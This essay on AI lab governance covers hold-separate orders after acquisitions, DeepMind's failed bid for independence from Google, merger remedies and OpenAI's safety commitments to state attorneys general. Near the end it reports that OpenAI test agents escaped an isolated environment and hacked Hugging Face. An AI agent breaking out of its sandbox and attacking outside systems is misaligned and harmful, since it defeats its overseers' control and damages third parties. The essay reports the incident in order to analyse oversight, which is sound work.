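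Manus is better evidence than Giphy that an authority can reverse the purchase of an AI company. It had its own product and customers, its founders were ready to run it again, and Meta had owned it for only a few months. According to the forum post *Manus Joins Meta* (2026), roughly 100 employees would join Meta. A large research lab that a buyer had owned for years would be much harder to separate from that buyer.

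### What makes a research lab harder to separate

Keeping an AI lab's staff would cost far more. Meta's maximum payment for Giphy's staff works out to more than $1 million for each of the 106 people Giphy employed in 2021. If a lab had 1,000 researchers who would each give up $3 million in shares by leaving the buyer, compensating them would cost $3 billion, and they could still resign once paid. After several years, many of the original researchers might already have left, as inventors often did after the biotech takeovers.

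Know-how cannot be returned. Meta's firewall stopped Manus and Meta from sharing anything new, but people on both sides kept what they had already learned. This mattered less for Giphy, because Meta had no GIF library of its own. After the acquisition of a research lab, people from both companies may have spent years exchanging unpublished methods for training models, and each side would still know the other's methods after a separation.

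Models are harder to divide than user records. Manus could delete data by date, because it knew what users had created after 29 December. Training a model on data changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and engineers have no reliable way to remove the effect of one source of data afterwards. If a lab and its owner had trained a model together on the owner's data, an authority would have to give the model to one of them, let both keep a copy, or make one of them train a replacement.

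Training a replacement takes a lot of computing power, which the lab would probably have obtained from its owner. The CMA let Meta keep providing Giphy's payroll for up to six months after the sale. A lab might need its former owner's chips for much longer, and its software might run well only on them. Until then, the former owner could still influence the lab, as Microsoft could influence OpenAI.

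There may also be no suitable buyer. The companies that can most easily afford a leading lab are other large technology companies, which might raise the same competition concerns. The lab could raise money from investors instead, but they would be funding a company that had just lost its main source of computing power. The CMA assessed whether Giphy's buyer was independent of Meta, was able and committed to compete, and would cause new competition problems. It had no test for safety governance, so a similar sale could give a lab to an owner with weaker safety rules.

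### What an early hold-separate order can do

An authority can avoid many of these problems if it acts before the two companies integrate. For a lab, a hold-separate order would have to keep the staff on their old contracts, bar the buyer from the lab's code and data, and stop the two from training models together. The lab could then leave with its own models and most of its own people. The FTC would have had none of these advantages if it had won an order to sell Instagram thirteen years after the acquisition.

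An order to keep things as they were has to come very early. In the 25 days before the CMA acted on Giphy, Meta moved the staff and the sales team disappeared. The order could not restore them, so the CMA later needed the payments and the plan for a new sales strategy. An order on the day of closing, or a rule that made buyers wait for clearance, would have left much less to rebuild.

Such an order also depends on the buyer to report honestly. The CMA directed Meta and Giphy to appoint a monitoring trustee and required Meta to report regularly, but in October 2021 it fined Meta £50.5 million for failing to report properly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2021) noted that this was the first time the CMA had found that a company "consciously" refused to report everything required. The CMA fined Meta again in February 2022. An authority would find it even harder to check whether a lab's researchers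 were sharing ideas with their new colleagues.

A long separation can also damage the business it is meant to protect. Under the order, Meta had to give Giphy enough resources to carry out its pre-merger plans. A lab's plans might have assumed billions of dollars from new investors, and the buyer would have little reason to spend that much on a company it might have to sell. Strict rules could also prevent the lab from using the buyer's chips. The CMA's *Facebook, Inc (now Meta Platforms, Inc) / Giphy, Inc merger inquiry* lists about forty amendments and exemptions to the Giphy order, and a lab would probably need more. A lab held separate for three years might remain intact but have models too outdated to compete.

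## DeepMind's attempts to secure independence inside Google

DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate a separation from Google similar to the one the CMA ordered between Meta and Giphy. They began before the 2014 sale and continued until 2021. Theirs is the best-documented case of safety promises attached to the sale of an AI lab. Most of the detail comes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which relies largely on interviews with participants.

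### The terms of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in *1843* magazine, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the lab's sale to Google, and DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity. Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board and not to use the lab's technology for weapons or surveillance.

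The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterwards, their main threat was to resign.

At least part of the bargain seems to have been in writing. The *1843* article described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, signed before the sale, that would put the ethics board in control of any AGI DeepMind built. Neither company has published it, so outsiders cannot check how it defined AGI or who chose the board's members. The ban on weapons and surveillance has no published text either.

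A signed agreement would still have been hard to enforce. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over it, and Google owned DeepMind after the sale, so the lab's directors would have had to sue a shareholder that could replace them. Founders who had signed personally could have sued, but courts usually award compensation for financial loss, and a founder would lose no money if a safety board stopped meeting.

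### One meeting of the ethics board

The board met once, in August 2015, and Mallaby describes the meeting as a failure. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Musk hosted the meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, and the others present included Hassabis, the Google co-founder Larry Page and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk left convinced that Google did not intend to accept limits on its power.

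Four months later, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a new competitor. Google therefore had a fair objection to sharing its plans with them, whatever its own intentions. An outside board needs members who understand the technology and have no stake in a rival, but in 2015 many of the people who cared enough about AGI to serve were also inclined to fund its development.

### Project Mario

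That same month, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, and run some of its side ventures as separate companies. DeepMind's leaders then proposed a nine-member board for their lab, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

Five votes would have been a majority, so either side would have needed two of the independents to win a dispute. If Alphabet had been able to choose two of the three, it could have had a majority from the start. The board's powers would have mattered as much as its membership, because an owner that funds a lab can cut its budget without the safety board's approval.

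In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a usually nonbinding list of a deal's main points that precedes the contract. Mallaby writes that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

The head of Google's objection was reasonable. Google could give its life sciences business more freedom because its search engine did not depend on drug research. If search came to run on DeepMind's models, an independent board could delay a Google product, and Google would be paying for research it might not be able to use. But a safety board also has more to worry about when a lab's models reach billions of people through Google's products.

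DeepMind's plan for independence, code-named Project Mario, was to become a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has no shareholders, so nobody can take it over by buying shares. Its members each promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. They usually appoint the directors, so the company's independence depends on who the members are.

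The plan also relied on pledges of outside funding. Other backers would make a lab's threat to leave more convincing, but DeepMind would have needed a great deal of money. It lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. At that rate of loss, £1 billion in pledges would have lasted about two years, or less if other Alphabet companies, DeepMind's only source of revenue, had stopped paying for its work. Google also owned the lab's code and patents, so staff who left without its agreement would have had to start again.

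A second term sheet, in 2018, collapsed too. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. According to Singh's (2021) summary of the same report, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

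In April 2023, as OpenAI's ChatGPT drew users and attention, Google merged DeepMind, which had earlier tried to leave the company, with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which was now responsible for Google's most important AI models.

### How far to trust the account

The *Journal* report and Mallaby's book both say that the talks lasted for years, that DeepMind wanted a structure like a non-profit's, and that Google ended the talks. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, but it published five years before the book, when nobody yet knew how the story would turn out. The Verge, in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), put the report in the context of long-running tension between DeepMind, which produced admired research, and Google, which paid for its losses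 and wanted products in return.

The details of Project Mario, especially the nine-member board, the term sheets and Pichai's objection, depend much more on Mallaby. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a senior fellow, Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed others. *Book review*, on LessWrong, calls his book a very good history of DeepMind.

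Someone who spent years on a negotiation is a good source for what each side offered but is less reliable on why it failed. By the time of the interviews, Hassabis worked for Pichai and had reason to describe the outcome as acceptable. Suleyman had left and was running a competing AI business at Microsoft. Neither company has published the term sheets, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

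### An independent panel for DeepMind Health

In 2016, as a trial of oversight on a small part of its work, DeepMind asked a group of outsiders to examine its health business and publish a report each year. The business, DeepMind Health, was building an app called Streams with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Streams alerted hospital doctors to signs of kidney injury.

The panel had nine members at its first report and eight by its second. Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired it, and its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the reviewers had full access to the health team's work. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that they had their own budget and no non-disclosure agreements, and urged other companies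 handling sensitive data to copy the idea. The panel could investigate and publish its findings, but it could not order DeepMind to do anything.

The panel's first report appeared in July 2017, two days after Britain's privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records. The hospital had agreed to share the records in 2015, before the panel existed, so the panel could not have prevented the breach. But Quartz reported that the panel's members, even with special access, did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data.

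The second report, in June 2018, dealt with the lab's relationship with its owner. The panel asked DeepMind to clarify its business model, and Huppert wrote that people were more worried about privacy than they had been a year earlier, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). Dominic King, who led the health team, welcomed the criticism in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (2018), writing that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

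Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would probably not continue. It said the panel was designed for a British business and did not suit a global one. Critics pointed out that DeepMind had promised to keep patients' data apart from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data.

The panel published criticism that DeepMind did not have to invite, and it raised the question of Google's role before the move. But it needed DeepMind's consent to continue, and it closed just as that question became urgent. A panel with a fixed term of, say, five years and money paid in advance would have lasted until 2021 and could have reported on the transfer to Google.

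### Weapons and surveillance

In 2018, after staff protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated international norms, and weapons. DeepMind had privately obtained similar restrictions four years earlier, but the new principles were public and covered the whole company.

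Google removed its list of prohibited AI uses on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change and argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. The new principles refer to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not rule out any particular use. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the update as a response to Google's latest understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks.

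Google has not said whether the 2014 ban still applies. If it does, it now covers far more, because the merged lab's technology includes Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In December 2025 the US Defense Department made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff. Whether that breaks the promise depends on the ban's wording, which is not public. Some accounts describe a ban on weapons, which office software for soldiers would not breach. *Time* described it in 2024 as a ban on military use, which would cover the Pentagon deal.

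The same *Time* article reported that about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts and create a new governance body to prevent future military use of its AI. They relied on Google's published principles because they could not hold Google to a private agreement they may never have read. Nine months later, Google removed its list of prohibited AI uses from those principles.

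### Publication

DeepMind built its reputation on openly published research, though publication isn't among the reported terms of the sale. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and begun holding "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months before publication. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that this was meant to protect Google's competitive position.

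This change came eleven years after the sale and about two after the merger with Google Brain, so competition from OpenAI is a likelier cause than the sale. Independent labs have become more secretive too. Delaying some papers may also be good for safety, since a paper can help people misuse a model. But a lab that decides for itself which findings are strategic can withhold embarrassing results as easily as dangerous ones, and outsiders rarely learn the reason.

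### Who decides on releases now

Google DeepMind's main written safety commitment is its Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in May 2024 and has revised three times, according to the version list on its website. The second version came out the same day Google dropped its list of banned uses of AI.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A model reaches another when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. This version, from April 2026, also adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm.

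Before first releasing a new frontier model to outsiders, staff test how close it is to these levels. If it has reached a critical one, they add safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. The same rule covers high-risk internal uses when the concern is that a model could speed up AI research or escape human control.

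The test of acceptable risk leaves a lot of room for judgement. Staff may consider, for example, which models are already public. Suppose a new Gemini model would help a novice attack computer networks, but a competitor's model already gives the same help with weaker safeguards. Google could conclude that releasing the new model adds little risk. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

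The framework's section on governance is one paragraph long and names no person or committee. A staff member at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, criticised this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post written in a personal capacity. The post praises the new tracked levels and stronger security, but objects that readers cannot tell who may block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also calls the framework vague about when Google would bring in outside experts.

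Google has other bodies that provide some oversight. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members advises on long-term risks and benefits. Some Alphabet directors are independent of management, but they owe their duties to Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders had wanted three independent members with votes, whereas the council only makes recommendations.

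This system can still hold back a product. On 30 September 2026 Google said it would, for the time being, give only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the next month, covers a trusted-access programme and safety testing by outside organisations. The delay presumably cost Google some revenue, so it is better evidence of restraint than a policy document. It does not show what would happen if Google's safety staff and its chief executive disagreed.

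Outsiders have had more trouble holding Google to its commitments. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety documentation for it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them, and the letter had no legal effect.

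The law has since given some outsiders more power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act also places safety duties on the makers of the most capable models. These laws do not require Google to set up any particular decision-making body, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

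### Influence or enforcement

| Promise | Written form | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board (2014) | Reportedly a signed agreement, unpublished | Google and DeepMind, perhaps the founders | Met once, in 2015 |
| No weapons or surveillance use (2014) | No published text | Unclear, but no outsider known | Google has not said whether it still applies |
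| Independent structure for DeepMind (2016 and 2018) | Two term sheets | Nobody | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
| Health review panel (2016) | Public announcement | Nobody, though the panel could publish criticism | Ended after the health team's move to Google |
| Google's list of banned AI uses (2018) | Public policy | Google | Removed in 2025 |
| Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Public policy, revised three times | Google and, since 2026, California's attorney general | In use |

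In Mallaby's account, Hassabis has come to believe that influence inside the company achieves more than formal structures. The 2023 merger is the best evidence for this view. If DeepMind had become independent, its safety board would have governed only DeepMind, while Google Brain went on building models under Google's rules. By staying, Hassabis gained charge of both groups. The board that met in 2015 is further evidence, because it had prominent outside members and still achieved nothing.

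On the other reading, the promises failed because no outsider could enforce them. The table partly supports this, since Google could end or ignore every arrangement made before the new laws without breaking any obligation an outsider could enforce. But two of the failures also had other causes. The ethics board had members with conflicting interests, and Google never agreed to Project Mario, so there was nothing to enforce.

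A case in which Hassabis and Google's management disagreed about safety and Hassabis won would help show which reading fits better, but no clear example is public. Influence works through private conversations, so the lack of public examples proves little, but it also means that nobody outside can check the claim. The public record on weapons fits poorly with Hassabis's view. The weapons ban was one of the terms of the sale he negotiated, and in 2025 he helped announce that Google was dropping its own version. He may have changed position for good reasons, but if someone outside Google had been able to enforce the promise, dropping it would have required that person's agreement too.

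Influence also depends on holding a position. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai, without the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis told staff that the change would leave more time to "help influence what is to come", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He may be right, since a chairman with Pichai's trust can do a great deal. But someone else now approves a release every few months, and Google decided to withhold Argon eight weeks after the handover.

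Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company on the same day to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Dean said the team would be freer outside a public company to make decisions that did not purely serve its financial interests. DeepMind's leaders had wanted similar freedom. But Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, so it will still depend on Google for much of what it needs.

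## Binding promises made when companies are sold

No outsider could make Google keep the promises it gave DeepMind's founders. Other buyers have made promises that a regulator or court could enforce, and in some cases someone checked the results. Most of the evidence comes from merger control, because companies often offer remedies to win clearance.

### How well merger remedies work

A commitment to keep an AI lab independent would be much more like a behavioural remedy than a divestiture. A company completes a divestiture on the day it sells the business, but it has to comply with a behavioural remedy for years, often under managers who had no part in agreeing to it.

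The FTC (2017) review of 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012 covered 400 markets and 79 divestitures to 121 buyers. Staff studied 50 of the orders closely, interviewing nearly 200 businesses, and judged 83% of them successes or qualified successes. In a qualified success, competition recovered but took more than two or three years. All the divestitures of whole operating businesses in the study succeeded, compared with about 70% of the divestitures of selected assets. The FTC was evaluating its own orders, though it did report failures.

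Kwoka (2018) compared average price rises from his book. Prices rose by about 7% after divestitures and 16% after promises about conduct, compared with 7.2% across all the mergers he had collected. He reasons that an effective remedy should leave prices where they were.

Vita had already criticised the comparison for its small number of cases. Another problem is that authorities demand remedies in the deals that worry them most. If a merger would have raised prices by 21% and a divestiture held the rise to 7%, the divestiture removed two-thirds of the harm, yet the comparison would show no benefit. The deals with conduct promises may have been the most harmful to begin with.

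European Commission staff examined 96 merger remedies from 40 cases in a study published in 2005. They found that 57% had clearly achieved their aim, 24% had partly done so and 7% had failed, according to the news summary *Merger Control*.

In February 2025 the Commission published a study of remedies that follow investigations into abuse of dominance and restrictive agreements, not mergers. The researchers analysed 108 decisions from 2003 to 2022 and examined twelve closely, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025). Companies had fully carried out most of the remedies, but fewer than half were effective, Simmons & Simmons' *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025) reports. A company can therefore keep its promise without solving the problem. For example, the owner of an AI lab could keep a safety board, send it papers on time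 and never change a decision because of it.

Divestitures can fail too. Supermarkets that changed hands in divestitures shrank and closed at significantly higher rates than comparable stores, according to research described by ProMarket. Delaprez (2025), in *Can Merger Remedies Cause More Harm than Good?*, studied a large divestiture in the American beer market and estimated that price coordination between brewers wiped out 80% to 133% of the gains. A figure above 100% means the divestiture did more harm than good.

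The European Commission still prefers divestitures. Boyce (2025) reported in *Behavioral remedies remain out of fashion at EU merger watchdog* that all nine deals the Commission approved with commitments in 2025 involved one. But founders who want their lab to stay independent under a new owner need a promise about conduct rather than a divestiture, because selling the lab again would undo the deal.

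### Google and Fitbit

Google won EU approval for its $2.1 billion purchase of the fitness tracker maker Fitbit in December 2020. *EU green-lights Google's $2.1 billion bid to buy Fitbit* (White, 2020) reports that Google promised to maintain access for rival health apps and device makers for ten years. Google also promised not to use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising, and to store that data separately from its advertising data. The Commission can extend the advertising promise by up to another ten years.

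The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking such a promise. It approved the London branch of ING Bank as a trustee to monitor Google's compliance and report back. The Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* lists the trustee's contact details so that other companies can raise questions directly.

Nearly six years later, no authority has announced a breach. The trustee's reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google has complied fully or the trustee has missed something. Germany's competition authority seems to trust the arrangement. When it later obtained wider promises from Google about personal data, it left Fitbit out because the EU obligations already applied, according to PYMNTS's *Google to Improve Data Control in Response to German Antitrust Watchdog*. Australia's competition authority rejected a similar offer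 from Google in the same month as the EU decision because it doubted that anyone could monitor and enforce it in Australia.

The promises Google made when it bought Fitbit protected Fitbit's users and rivals, but not Fitbit itself. Google therefore broke no commitment when it cut jobs in the division in January 2024 and Fitbit's founders left.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the accounts of people who used both services. Facebook offered this as a statement of fact rather than a promise, and the Commission cleared the deal without conditions. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy that allowed it to link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission then found that matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

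In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp, once in its merger filing and once in a reply to questions. Facebook said the errors were not intentional. The clearance stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did match users' accounts on the two services, and had found no serious competition problem.

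Facebook's fine was well under 1% of the roughly $19 billion price it announced for WhatsApp. The legal maximum was 1% of annual turnover for each of the two offences, or about $550 million in total on Facebook's 2016 revenue. If a false statement raises the chance of clearance by 15 percentage points, and the deal is worth $1 billion to the buyer, the statement is worth $150 million on average. A fine the size of Facebook's would be smaller than that gain, even if the authority were certain to find out.

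The Commission found out because WhatsApp had to tell its users about the new policy. The owner of an AI lab would not have to tell anyone if it changed who could see an unreleased model.

### SoftBank and Arm

When SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm for £24 billion in 2016, it gave post-offer undertakings, which are promises about what a buyer will do after a takeover. Bidders don't have to give undertakings, but they must comply with any they give (Oxford Faculty of Law, 2016).

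Britain introduced these undertakings after controversies involving Kraft and Pfizer, according to City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May*. In 2009 the American food company Kraft said it believed it could keep open a Cadbury factory near Bristol that Cadbury had planned to close. Kraft completed the takeover in February 2010 and announced the factory's closure within days. The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft but could not make it keep the factory open.

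A bidder can still give a statement of intention, which only has to be accurate and reasonable when the bidder makes it. If the bidder changes its mind within a year, it must consult the Panel and may have to announce the change, according to Osborne Clarke's *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court*.

SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge for five years and to at least double Arm's British workforce by the end of that period. The companies published Arm's staff numbers as of 5 September 2016, when it had 4,401 employees worldwide, according to City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs*. The doubled target was 3,498 British employees. SoftBank also promised to keep the share of technical staff at 76.7%, so it could not meet the target by hiring mostly non-technical staff.

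According to Conventus Law (2016), the Panel requires written reports on compliance, can make the company appoint an independent supervisor, and can ask a court to order compliance. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* reported that some of the staff SoftBank counted had transferred from its other businesses, which the rules allowed. The Panel announced no breach.

SoftBank's undertakings, which had never covered a resale of Arm, expired in September 2021. The following March, Arm said it would cut 12% to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. SoftBank's attempt to sell Arm to Nvidia had just collapsed, so the cuts may have had nothing to do with the expiry, but the Panel no longer had a promise to enforce.

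### Unilever and Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is the closest of these cases to an AI lab with a safety board. When the founders sold the ice cream maker to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000, they insisted on an independent board with authority to protect the brand and its reputation, according to a lawsuit by Ben & Jerry's reported in Fortune (2022). The board, which was also responsible for the company's social mission, was written into the merger agreement with no end date.

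In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the local brand rights to an Israeli businessman who would continue sales there. Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022, and the two sides settled that December. In 2024 the board went to court again, accusing Unilever of silencing its political statements.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream division as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake. That month Magnum removed Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board. It told three other directors they would lose their seats unless they completed training, signed what the board called an "allegiance pledge" and accepted new eligibility rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). Magnum also set retroactive nine-year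 term limits. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

The former directors say Magnum broke the 2000 agreement. Magnum says they had become ineligible and the contract allowed its actions, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). The directors' amended complaint in May 2026 alleged a "coordinated effort" to strip the board of its powers, BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reported.

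Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that on 21 August a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The judge also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever, Mishra (2026) explains in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*.

If the directors are right, a buyer can break such an agreement faster than a court can respond, but if Magnum is right, the agreement always allowed the owner to change the rules on who could serve. Either way, the owner was able to remove the directors, who were best placed to enforce the agreement, and the board lost its independent members within about two months, while a lawsuit over its powers was already under way.

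The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted much longer than DeepMind's ethics board. The directors served for more than two decades before they first sued, and they took public positions that a consumer goods company would probably have avoided.

### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI made promises about safety in October 2025 as part of a restructuring, not a sale. A non-profit controlled the company, which wanted a more conventional structure to make raising money easier. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. Their attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments, which the California Department of Justice published in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

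The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The main terms on safety are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety, under a separate contract.
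- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

Delaware obtained similar terms, including advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These terms are far stronger than any DeepMind is known to have obtained.

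OpenAI's memorandum with California has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. The San Francisco Superior Court settles any dispute over it, but it sets no penalty for a breach. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, but the state would have to go to court to block the change. Many of the protections last only as long as the non-profit keeps its special shares, and the non-profit's board decides whether to give them up. Nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board.

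Outsiders can only ask the attorneys general to act. A coalition of campaigners asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to assess whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, according to the Economic Security Project.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met and eight as "presumed" met, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Outsiders can easily check four of the five it rated as met, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters.

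The fifth is the committee's power to halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. His testimony is the best evidence in any of these cases that a safety promise changed what a lab did, though nobody has published the length or cost of the delays.

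OpenAI also had a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the non-profit's board. It chose the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

The commitments did not prevent a serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not have to stop. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. Its wider authority over how OpenAI develops models could have helped, but only if the committee knew about the problem. Its members are part-time, and the campaigners found no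 public sign that it had its own staff.

Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California sued on 16 November. A year earlier, California Attorney General Bonta had said that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

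California sued OpenAI under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give his office detailed information about other incidents. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

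Those laws apply to companies that have never signed a memorandum. A public promise about safety may therefore be easier to enforce than a private one like DeepMind's, because the state can argue that a company misled the public by breaking it.

### Terms that seem to matter

| Promise or statement | Who can enforce it | How they get information | End date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Fitbit | European Commission | Monitoring trustee | 2031, partly extendable | No breach announced |
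| Facebook on WhatsApp | European Commission | Facebook's own filings | None | False statement, €110 million fine |
| SoftBank on Arm | Takeover Panel | Written reports | September 2021 | No breach announced |
| Unilever on Ben & Jerry's | The board, through the courts | Directors' own knowledge | None | Independent directors gone, lawsuit continuing |
| OpenAI on safety | Two attorneys general | Meetings, notices, subpoenas | None | Some terms met, others disputed |

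Measurable terms have the best record. SoftBank had to employ 3,498 people in Britain, and OpenAI had to appoint one more director by a set date. By contrast, Ben & Jerry's founders asked Unilever to respect a social mission, and the two sides disagreed about what that required. But a company can meet a measurable target minimally, as SoftBank did by counting transferred staff. A buyer can promise that a named committee will receive test results 30 days before each release, which an outsider could check, though it cannot promise a measurable amount of safety.

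An enforcer outside the company also seems to help. The best comparison is between Kraft and SoftBank, which both made promises about British jobs. The Panel could enforce only SoftBank's promises, and only Kraft went back on its promises within days. However, Kraft had promised to keep open a factory that its previous owner had already decided to close, while SoftBank had promised to expand a growing company. Ben & Jerry's had a board that could sue, but no enforcer safe from removal by the owner.

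An enforcer also needs information. The Commission has a trustee for Fitbit, but for WhatsApp it relied on what Facebook told it and learned the truth two years late. California has regular meetings with OpenAI, yet had to use subpoenas after the Hugging Face attack and says the answers were inadequate. A right to meetings is probably much less useful than a monitor with its own access to the company's systems.

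The evidence is too limited to show whether penalties make companies keep these promises. Only Facebook has paid a penalty, and nobody can tell whether the threat of a fine has made Google keep its promises about Fitbit.

The effect of end dates is also hard to judge. SoftBank and Google are not known to have broken their promises, which had end dates, but a promise is easier to keep for five years than for 25. An end date may also persuade a buyer to accept stricter terms. A lab's promise might expire just as its models become dangerous, so founders could have it end after an event, such as an independent finding that the models are safe, instead of on a set date.

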